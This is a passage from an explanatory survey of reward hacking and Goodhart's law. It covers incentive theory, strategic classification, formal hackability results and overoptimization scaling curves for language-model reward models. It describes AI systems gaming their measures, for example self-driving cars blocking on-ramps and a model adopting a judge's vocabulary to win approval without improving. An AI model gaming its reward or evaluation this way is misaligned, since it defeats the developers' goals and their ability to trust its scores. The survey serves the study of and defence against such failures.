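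Holmstrom and Milgrom find some business patterns that fit this argument. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants typically kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains usually received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchise owners benefit if their restaurant becomes more valuable, so a strong sales incentive is less likely to make them neglect the restaurant. Contracts for commercial buildings often include penalties or rewards for finishing on time, whereas contracts for home renovation rarely do, perhaps because homeowners have more trouble checking quality. The evidence is only suggestive. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home renovation plans also change often, which would make a deadline hard to enforce.

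Their model also suggests giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The employer can then pay the first person by results without drawing effort away from the unmeasured tasks. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A school could have different teachers for arithmetic and creative writing, but it would struggle to have one person write the content of an essay and another make sure it is honest.

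Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI systems. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among many kinds of quality, and the reward model scores only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the system's behaviour. In the square-root example, with a budget of 10 and a reward model that gives the measured quality its correct weight, the system divides its effort equally at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5 it acts as if the unmeasured quality were worth half its true value, so it puts 8 into the measured quality and 2 into the unmeasured one, for a goal value of 4.24. As λ approaches 1, the split approaches 10 and 0, as it did for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot.

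The model can also explain why AI systems exaggerate a quality that the reward model does measure. If the reward model scores longer answers higher than their length deserves, the system puts too much effort into length. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable under their assumptions, but they prove only that the system does worse than an ideal one with the same budget, not that it does worse than it did before training. The fixed budget also means that improving one quality worsens another. This excludes complements, where improving one quality helps another, and training that makes a system better at everything.

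### Published rules

Banks, universities and employers increasingly use algorithms to decide whom to accept, and applicants adapt to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a university that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is an unreliable defence, because it may leak and outsiders can often infer it from who gets in.

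Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, then each applicant changes their features if acceptance is worth the effort or money required. A decision-maker who knows roughly how much effort or money changes take can allow for them in advance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a threshold of 50 would separate good applicants from bad ones perfectly if nobody gamed it. When applicants can raise their number with some effort, a threshold of 52 separates them perfectly, because the good applicants below 52 find it worthwhile to reach it and the bad ones don't. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues found that a rule designed this way was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a small amount of gaming.

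The higher threshold restores the decision-maker's accuracy but burdens applicants between 50 and 52, who deserve acceptance and must now use resources to make a change that benefits nobody. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites earlier findings of this social burden, and of unfair results when some groups can game a rule more easily than others.

Hardt and colleagues define applicants' quality by their original features, so in their model changing a feature never makes anyone a better applicant. Miller and colleagues drop that assumption and use causal diagrams to distinguish *gaming*, which changes only the decision, from *improvement*, which also changes the quality that the decision-maker cares about. They prove that designing a rule that leads people to improve is at least as hard as discovering which features cause that quality. A rule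 can still lead to improvement even if it rewards a feature that has no effect on quality. For example, a test mark doesn't make anyone skilled, but applicants will study if studying makes the mark easier to raise. Studying and raising the mark are then complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. *Gaming Helps!* shows that a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter can find out by observing what happens when applicants change them.

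An adversary can exploit a measure even when the decision-maker only selects among options and offers no reward. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who learns which measure the regulator will use, then promotes options that serve the agent's own aims and have large errors in M. Suppose a ministry uses a noisy score to pick the best of 1,000 bridge designs. G and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the winner's score averages 4.58, and half of that is error. A company that has studied the scoring method then submits one more design, with a true value of 0 and an error of 6. That design wins about 99% of the time. An error that large would occur by chance about once in a billion designs, so the ministry would have almost no reason to expect it from data on honest designs.

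## Which imperfect measures are safe to optimize

Developers can't remove every error from a measure, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. A constant error is harmless because it doesn't change how M ranks the options. The strictest standard of safety generalizes this case by requiring that changes that raise M never lower G. Very few measures meet this standard. Weaker standards admit more measures, but they guarantee safety for only some of the policies an optimizer might reach.

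### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state the strict standard for systems that act over many steps. They use a *Markov decision process*, the usual model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the system chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and later rewards usually count for less. A policy's *visit counts* are the average number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. The policy's total is the sum of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state, so every policy has a total M and a total G.

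M and G are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise M and lower G. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. They are always unhackable if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same total.

Suppose a system can follow one of three policies, and a developer is considering two measures.

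| Policy | Goal | Fine measure | Coarse measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If A, B and C are the only policies available, neither measure is hackable. The fine measure ranks them in the same order as the goal, and the coarse one ties B with C but doesn't reverse any pair. If the system can also flip a coin at the start to choose between following A and following C, both measures become hackable, because this new policy scores higher than B on both measures but is worse than B on the goal.

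B's score on the fine measure is too close to C's. On the goal, B is as good as following A 60% of the time and C otherwise, but it scores only as well as following A 40% of the time. Any mixture that follows A between 40% and 60% of the time therefore beats B on the measure and loses to it on the goal. This conflict disappears only if B scores exactly 6. The same reasoning applies to every other policy, so a measure that is safe for all mixtures must be a rescaled copy of the goal.

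Most reinforcement learning uses policies without memory, which can't make one random choice and stick to it. In a hallway, a system that chooses once between "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one end, whereas a system that chooses again at every step wanders. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds for policies without memory. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can shift its visit counts in any direction that the environment allows. M and G each rise fastest in one direction. If those directions are even 1° apart, some change lies at 89.5° to M's direction and 90.5° to G's, so it slightly raises M and lowers G.

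Their theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all sufficiently small changes to it. On such a set, M and G are hackable if neither is trivial and they order the policies differently. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but nothing else about the environment.

### Restricting the policies

The theorem still applies when the set includes only policies within some small margin of the best, because a tiny change to one of the better ones leaves it inside the margin. It also applies to policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

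Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never randomize, are different. Skalse and colleagues show that for any goal on a finite set, there is a non-trivial, unhackable measure that orders the policies differently from the goal. Changing the goal's rewards gradually towards their opposites and stopping at the first tie produces such a measure, because two policies must tie before they can switch places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, as in any set of only two policies, tying one pair ties every pair, and the measure is trivial.

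The theorem guarantees that some safe measure exists, but not that the measure a developer has in mind is safe. The choice can also be very narrow. For example, an environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For each order in which a reward function can rank them, only one of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the measure trivial.

For example, suppose a household robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A measure that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a higher count never comes with fewer clean rooms. A measure that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a measure that counts all three equally is safe. It stops being safe if the kitchen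 is worth 3, because it then ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, a measure can safely leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail it includes.

Even the first measure fails if the robot can randomize. If the robot cleans only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time, it averages 0.5 on both the measure and the goal. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 on the measure and 1 on the goal, so the policy that is worse for the goal scores higher on the measure.

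### Hackable but not hacked

Under this definition, a measure is hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not an optimizer would take it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable measure is far from certain to be hacked. For example, when M and G point 1° apart, an optimizer that moves in M's direction raises G at 99.98% of the fastest possible rate. A measure is also hackable when goal and error are independent and normally distributed, because some high-scoring options are worse than some low-scoring ones, but harder selection still always raises the average goal value of the selected options.

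The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't reflect an asymmetry in the danger. A complicated behaviour with a low M and a high G does little harm, because an optimizer is unlikely to find it. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change. Simple behaviours with the same scores are more worrying, because the system may learn them early, which makes the measure look trustworthy, and later abandon them for something that scores higher on M.

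In other respects the definition is too lenient. Wahi reports that changing a language model's prompt raised an automatic judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects was unchanged. Most people would call this reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the measure is hackable under the definition, because the goal didn't fall. The definition also doesn't count a fall in the goal when the measure stays the same. In the three-policy example, moving from B to C leaves the coarse measure at 0 while the goal falls from 6 to 0, and optimizing the measure does nothing to prevent the move.

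One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for *world models*, which predict the consequences of a system's actions. Here M is the total reward a policy would earn if the predictions were right, and G is the total reward it actually earns. If reversals of any size count, the same impossibility result holds. The relaxed definition counts a reversal only when M is higher for one policy by more than ε and G is higher for the other by more than ε. If M and G differ by at most B for every policy, such a reversal can occur only if B exceeds ε.

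Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the predicted probability of any set of next states is off by at most δ. No reversal larger than ε can then occur as long as the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ at 1% and ε equal to one step's maximum reward, H is 11 steps. Raising H to 101 steps requires a δ of 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times as long needs predictions a hundred times as accurate.

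### Turning at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the path an optimizer takes. It treats each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions, whose corners are policies that never randomize. M and G are two arrows in this space, each pointing in the direction in which its total rises fastest. The angle θ between the arrows is zero exactly when M and G order all policies identically.

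Inside the polytope, an optimizer can move straight along M's arrow, and G rises too if θ is less than 90°. When it reaches a face, it must slide along the face in whichever direction still raises M, and this may lower G.

Suppose a robot can work up to 4 hours a day, spending x hours on the kitchen and y on the attic. The goal is 3x + y and the measure is x + 3y, so their arrows, (3, 1) and (1, 3), are about 53° apart.

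| Stage | x | y | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the 4-hour limit | 1 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| End | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

At first, the robot adds three attic hours for each kitchen hour, and both totals rise. Once it has no spare time, it can raise M only by moving time from the kitchen to the attic. An hour in each room is worth as much as before, so this example doesn't depend on diminishing returns, unlike the earlier one with square roots.

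A boundary doesn't always cause harm. If the measure is 3x + 2y, the angle is about 15°. The robot reaches the limit at x = 2.4 and y = 1.6, where G is 8.8. It then moves its remaining attic time to the kitchen, which raises G to 12, the maximum. In higher dimensions, the path may hit many faces. After each turn, M rises more slowly per unit of distance because the path runs more nearly sideways to M's arrow. Sideways moves are the most likely to lower G, so the risk grows with optimization pressure.

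Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the goal falls in small artificial environments, including grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They started from a random goal and made a series of measures by blending it with a second random reward function. The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The falls tended to be larger when θ was larger, but the number of states had no clear effect.

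The 19.3% figure depends on the method used to generate the measures and includes even tiny drops, so it isn't an estimate for real projects. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed measures by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Both results are consistent with the theory, in which nearly every measure is hackable but only some optimizers do harm.

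The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer knows that θ is at most some value. The optimizer should stop when the next step would raise M, per unit of distance, by less than

sin θ × the length of M's arrow.

Beyond that point, at least one goal within the allowed angle would fall. In the first robot example, the threshold is 2.53. M rises by 3.16 per unit of distance on the way to the limit and by 1.41 along the limit, so the rule stops the robot when it reaches the limit, where G peaks. In the second example, the threshold is 0.95 and M rises by 0.71 along the limit. The rule again stops the robot at the limit, where G is 8.8, although continuing would have raised G to 12. The rule doesn't distinguish this goal from one at the same angle on the other side of M's arrow, which would fall if the robot turned to follow the limit.

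In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the goal, but stopping early also missed some goal reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random environments to about 44% in the cliff grids. Some runs gained from stopping early, but on average goal reward was higher when the optimizer ignored the rule and continued to the end. The method therefore suits cases where any fall would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also relies on a correct limit on θ. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

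### Measures that correlate with the goal

People usually choose a measure because it tracks the goal in situations they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. It calls a measure M an *r-correlated proxy* for the goal G if the two have correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy achieves a lower G than the reference policy. The definition excludes measures that never tracked the goal, and it sets a threshold for how bad a result must be to count.

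One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the measure is average speed. With ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the highway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data on normal driving would contain little evidence of it.

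The other tests used a pandemic simulator whose measure left out the political damage from restrictions, an insulin controller rewarded partly for saving money, a chatbot scored by a small reward model, and a toy robot that waters tomatoes. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model stood in for the goal. The table shows the median G over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | M optimized, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
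|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimization made every policy worse than its reference policy. The last column uses a penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from a theorem. Let ΔM and ΔG be the changes from the reference policy, each in standard deviations under that policy. Then

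ΔG ≥ (ΔM − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each state and action, divide the new policy's frequency by the reference policy's. The average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1, is χ². KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so making an output 1,000 times as likely adds far more to χ² than to KL.

The proof measures M and G in standard deviations and writes M as r times G plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise M by visiting places where the remainder is high, which does not raise G. But a shift of size χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any gain in M beyond that must come from G.

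Ordinary optimization quickly passes the point where the theorem guarantees that G rises. Suppose scores are normal, r is 0.8, and the optimizer uses exponential tilting. At a KL of 0.5 nats, M has risen by 1 standard deviation, χ² is 1.72, and G must have risen by at least 0.27. At 2 nats, M has risen by 2 standard deviations and χ² is 53.6, so the theorem allows G to have fallen by as much as 3.0. If M and G were jointly normal, G would have risen by 1.6. At the 10 nats typical of OpenAI's early training runs, ruling out a fall would require a correlation of about 0.99999998.

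The theorem also covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does, so it offers no guarantee if the only way to improve is to do something new. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some environments a policy exists that is better on both M and G, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy. Even then, optimizing the right-hand side of the inequality prevents hacking, because staying with the reference policy is always an option.

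For systems that act over many steps, a penalty must compare the situations that policies reach, as well as the actions they choose. If the insulin controller's policy gives slightly less insulin each time, it looks much like the reference policy at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone can rule out hacking in general. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

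The results in the table are probably better than a developer would get, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest G, which a developer can't observe. A policy that avoids harm can still miss most of the possible gain. In the pandemic simulator, a policy trained directly on the goal reached −2.65, so the penalized policy achieved only about 11% of the available improvement. The chatbot experiment had no such comparison, because a policy optimized hard enough could hack the larger reward model too.

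*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, training the policy to do as well as possible on the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In several environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

### Low average error, high regret

A reward model that does well on held-out data can still lead an optimizer to a terrible policy, because the optimizer changes how often each output occurs. *Regret* is the difference in G between the best available policy and the one the optimizer picks, and it can be high even when average error on the data is low.

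Suppose the goal G has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary outputs, and the reward model's score M equals G on these outputs. One output in 10,000 is a persuasive false answer with a G of −5 and an M of 5. The average error is then 0.001, and the correlation between M and G is 0.995. A test on 1,000 outputs would include no such false answers about 90% of the time.

A policy that always gives the false answer is 9.2 nats from the reference policy. If ordinary scores are normally distributed, a policy that moved the same distance towards better ordinary answers would bring both M and G to about 4.3. The false answer scores higher than this on M but 9.3 points lower on G. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem allows G to fall about 5 standard deviations below its level under the reference policy, and the actual fall is almost exactly that large.

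More generally, let ε be the average size of the error on the data, and suppose that a policy makes no output more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The policy's average error is then at most Cε. Maximizing M within this limit gives a regret of at most 2Cε relative to the best policy within the limit, because M can be too high by Cε for the chosen policy and too low by Cε for the best one. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so best-of-10 in the example has an average error of at most 0.01. For the policy that always gives the false answer, C is 10,000 and the average error is 10.

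A low enough average error ε would, in principle, make any amount of optimization safe. If every possible output has a probability of at least p in the data, no single error can exceed ε/p. But a long answer often has a probability below one in 100 million, so keeping every error below 1 this way would require an average error below one in 100 million.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | Policies covered | What the developer must know | Guarantee |
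|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Any two in the chosen set | That M and G never rank a pair in opposite orders | Raising M never lowers G |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Those on the optimizer's path | An upper limit on θ | G doesn't fall before the stopping point |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Those that visit only what the reference policy visits | r and χ² | G can't fall below a known limit |
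| Average-error limit | Those that make no output more than C times as likely as in the data | C and ε | Regret is at most 2Cε |

In the simplest case, a single prompt with a single response, the cosine of the angle θ and the correlation r differ only in how they weight the outputs. The cosine is the correlation between M and G over all possible outputs, each counted once, while Laidlaw and colleagues' r counts each output as often as the reference policy produces it. A developer can estimate r by having people rate ordinary samples. But nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so θ depends mostly on how the reward model scores text that nobody would think to rate.

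## Overoptimization curves in language models

Developers can't use these guarantees to work out how hard they can push a particular reward model before the outputs get worse. The direct way to find out is to apply different amounts of pressure and have people judge the results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies against one reward model, let each move a different distance from the reference policy, and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences.

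Each point on such a curve takes many human judgements, and finding a formula for the curve takes many points.

### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing people with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose score counts as the goal G for the purposes of the experiment. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI had originally trained it for the InstructGPT language models. The experiment had four steps:

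1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% went into a test set.
3. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons.
4. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

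They shifted the scores so that the policy averaged 0 before optimization, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score of a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL.

The pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

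In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with publicly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They stopped at n = 12,500 because generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

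### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of KL. For best-of-n, the curves fit

G = d × (α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning they fit

G = d × (α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the β of exponential tilting. In the first formula, α is the slope at d = 0, the rate at which the goal improves with d before overoptimization slows it. In the second, α is the gain at a KL of 1 nat, where log d is zero. In both, β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The bend is gentler in the second formula because log d grows much more slowly than d.

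The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, but it extrapolated much worse. Another version needed an extra constant, and its best fits came close to the formula they kept.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

- the peak is at d = α/(2β), which is a KL of α²/(4β²),
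- its height is α²/(4β), and
- the goal is back at its starting value at d = α/β, or four times the KL of the peak.

The peak is at α/(2β), though a caption in the paper gives this as the maximum score. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1). The goal returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

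The constants changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size and only β had to change. A developer who has measured a few small reward models could therefore estimate the height of the peak for a larger one.

A curve with two free constants can fit a simple hump fairly easily, so correctly predicting new data is better evidence for a formula than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores stayed close to the extrapolated curve. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the full runs when they chose the formula. They did not find a satisfactory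 formula for the proxy score, which rose faster at high KL than their fits implied.

### Two kinds of error growth

The proxy score was roughly proportional to d at high KL. If its slope is s, the average error under best-of-n is

M − G = (s − α)d + βd².

One part of the error grows with the square root of KL and the other with KL itself. The table uses made-up constants (s = 1.4, α = 1 and β = 0.2) to show the effect.

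| n | KL, nats | M | G | First part of error | Second part of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.66 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 3.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.43 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 5.01 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2.56 |

As the number of samples rises from 4 to 60,000, the first part grows fourfold and the second about sixteenfold. The gain peaks at 1,400 samples, but a developer who went far past that point would lose little of it, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples per answer. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, and some of Coste and colleagues' runs went past 150 nats.

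Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the two parts. They attributed the first to regressional effects, since normally distributed noise alone would never make the goal fall, and the second mostly to extremal effects, as the policy moves towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. Causal effects, such as those that arise when a proxy rewards length because informative answers happen to be long, would look like regressional ones. They expected no adversarial effects because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might fail for models that can.

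The experiments didn't test this interpretation of the constants. The answer with the higher gold score always won, so the comparisons contained no random noise, and any "noise" in the proxy must come from what it failed to learn. A straight line also fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, which makes s, and therefore the split, imprecise. The curve can also bend for other reasons, including heavy-tailed error and error that is larger for bad outputs. Gao and colleagues also suggest that the loss from the β term has no limit. That is true of the formula, but 10 nats is too little to show whether it is true of language models.

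The curve can also take shapes other than a hump. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the goal can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the error relates to the outputs the optimizer favours.

### Training without a reward model

Since 2023, many developers have skipped the separate reward model. Their methods start from the exponential-tilting formula for the best policy. Solving it for the score gives

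M(y) = (1/β) × [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z].

The constant Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores. Every policy therefore implies a set of score differences. If β is 1 and a policy has made answer *a* three times as likely as before while leaving *b* unchanged, *a*'s implied score is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than *b*'s. By the usual formula for raters' choices, a person should then prefer *a* to *b* 75% of the time. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, adjusts the policy itself until such predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. IPO and SLiC are variants that penalize wrong predictions differently.

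Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods, even though the methods never search for outputs with a high score. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using all three methods and seven settings for how far the policy could move. As the goal, they used the share of prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one.

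This share was highest at an intermediate KL. In most runs with a loose limit on KL, the policy was best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The researchers also tried penalizing length, since DPO is known to make answers longer, but the decline remained.

They fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these results, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. So the data support a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which of the 2022 formulas describes it better.

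Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference policy. One rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody rated the third. DPO then requires only that the first two answers be equally likely. A policy can meet this requirement by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by producing the unrated third answer nearly every time and the other two equally rarely. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved much of their probability to sequences that weren't in the data. The errors a reward model would make on unrated outputs are therefore still present, but in the policy itself.

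Among models of the same size, the implied score's accuracy in predicting people's choices had no clear relationship to the quality of the summaries, so it was of little use for detecting overoptimization.

### How far a given amount of data goes

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more optimization, but they couldn't describe the effect of data as neatly as that of model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't.

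Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law that covers both data and KL. Let D be the number of comparisons (they write M for it) and K the most KL that the policy may use. The achievable gain in G is then roughly proportional to

√min(log D, K).

While K is below about log D, moving the policy farther from the reference policy could still improve it. Above that, only more data can help.

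They derive the law from a simplified model:

- Each possible answer has a value G, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Any given answer suits a given prompt with probability p.
- The data consist of comparisons between D pairs of answers, chosen without knowing their values or the prompt.
- The reference policy picks an answer without any information about its value, so it gets μ on average.

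Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pD)}).

The proof has two halves. The first limits what a policy can gain with K nats of KL, however good its information is. It starts from a general inequality for any quantity f and any two distributions P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P describe the optimized policy, let Q describe the reference policy, and let f be t × (G − μ) for some positive number t. Because the reference policy chooses blindly, the G it gets is normally distributed, and e^f averages e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes

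t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

This holds for every t. Dividing by t gives an upper limit on the gain, which is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh proved the same square-root limit for sub-Gaussian scores.

The second half limits what anyone could learn from D comparisons, even with unlimited KL. The comparisons involve at most 2D different answers, of which on average at most 2pD suit the prompt. They contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best suitable answer among those compared, or some other answer if all of these are below average. Let Z be the gain from doing this perfectly. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(G − μ)) over the suitable compared answers, because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2),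 so the average of e^(tZ) is at most

(1 + 2pD) × e^(t²σ²/2).

The logarithm of this average is at least t times the average of Z. Dividing by t and again choosing the best t shows that the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pD)).

For example, suppose there are 300,000 comparisons, 1% of answers suit any given prompt, and σ is 1. At most about 6,000 compared answers are relevant to a prompt. The gain can't exceed 4.17, and a policy needs no more than about 8.7 nats to reach that limit.

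The second half generously assumes that the exact value of every compared answer is known, so it covers any way of training a reward model, whether the labels are noisy or exact. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit by taking about √(2D) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. With plenty of data and KL, the resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

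Under the theorem, a policy that makes ideal use of the data stops improving once K passes the limit, but it doesn't get worse. Performance declines in actual experiments because reward models are confidently wrong about answers on which they have little data, and the theorem's model doesn't include this error.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies' training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, drawn from two prompts, to all 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. They repeated this with exponential tilting, and with noisy labels, about a third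 of which differed from the exact ones.

This tests the part of the law that concerns data, because the researchers used the gold score to pick the best n for each proxy. A developer can't do that and would usually get a somewhat lower gold score.

The table compares how well √(log D) and log D fit the results in seven of the ten settings. R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, and both fits have two free constants.

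| Proxy | Labels | Method | R² for √(log D) | R² for log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
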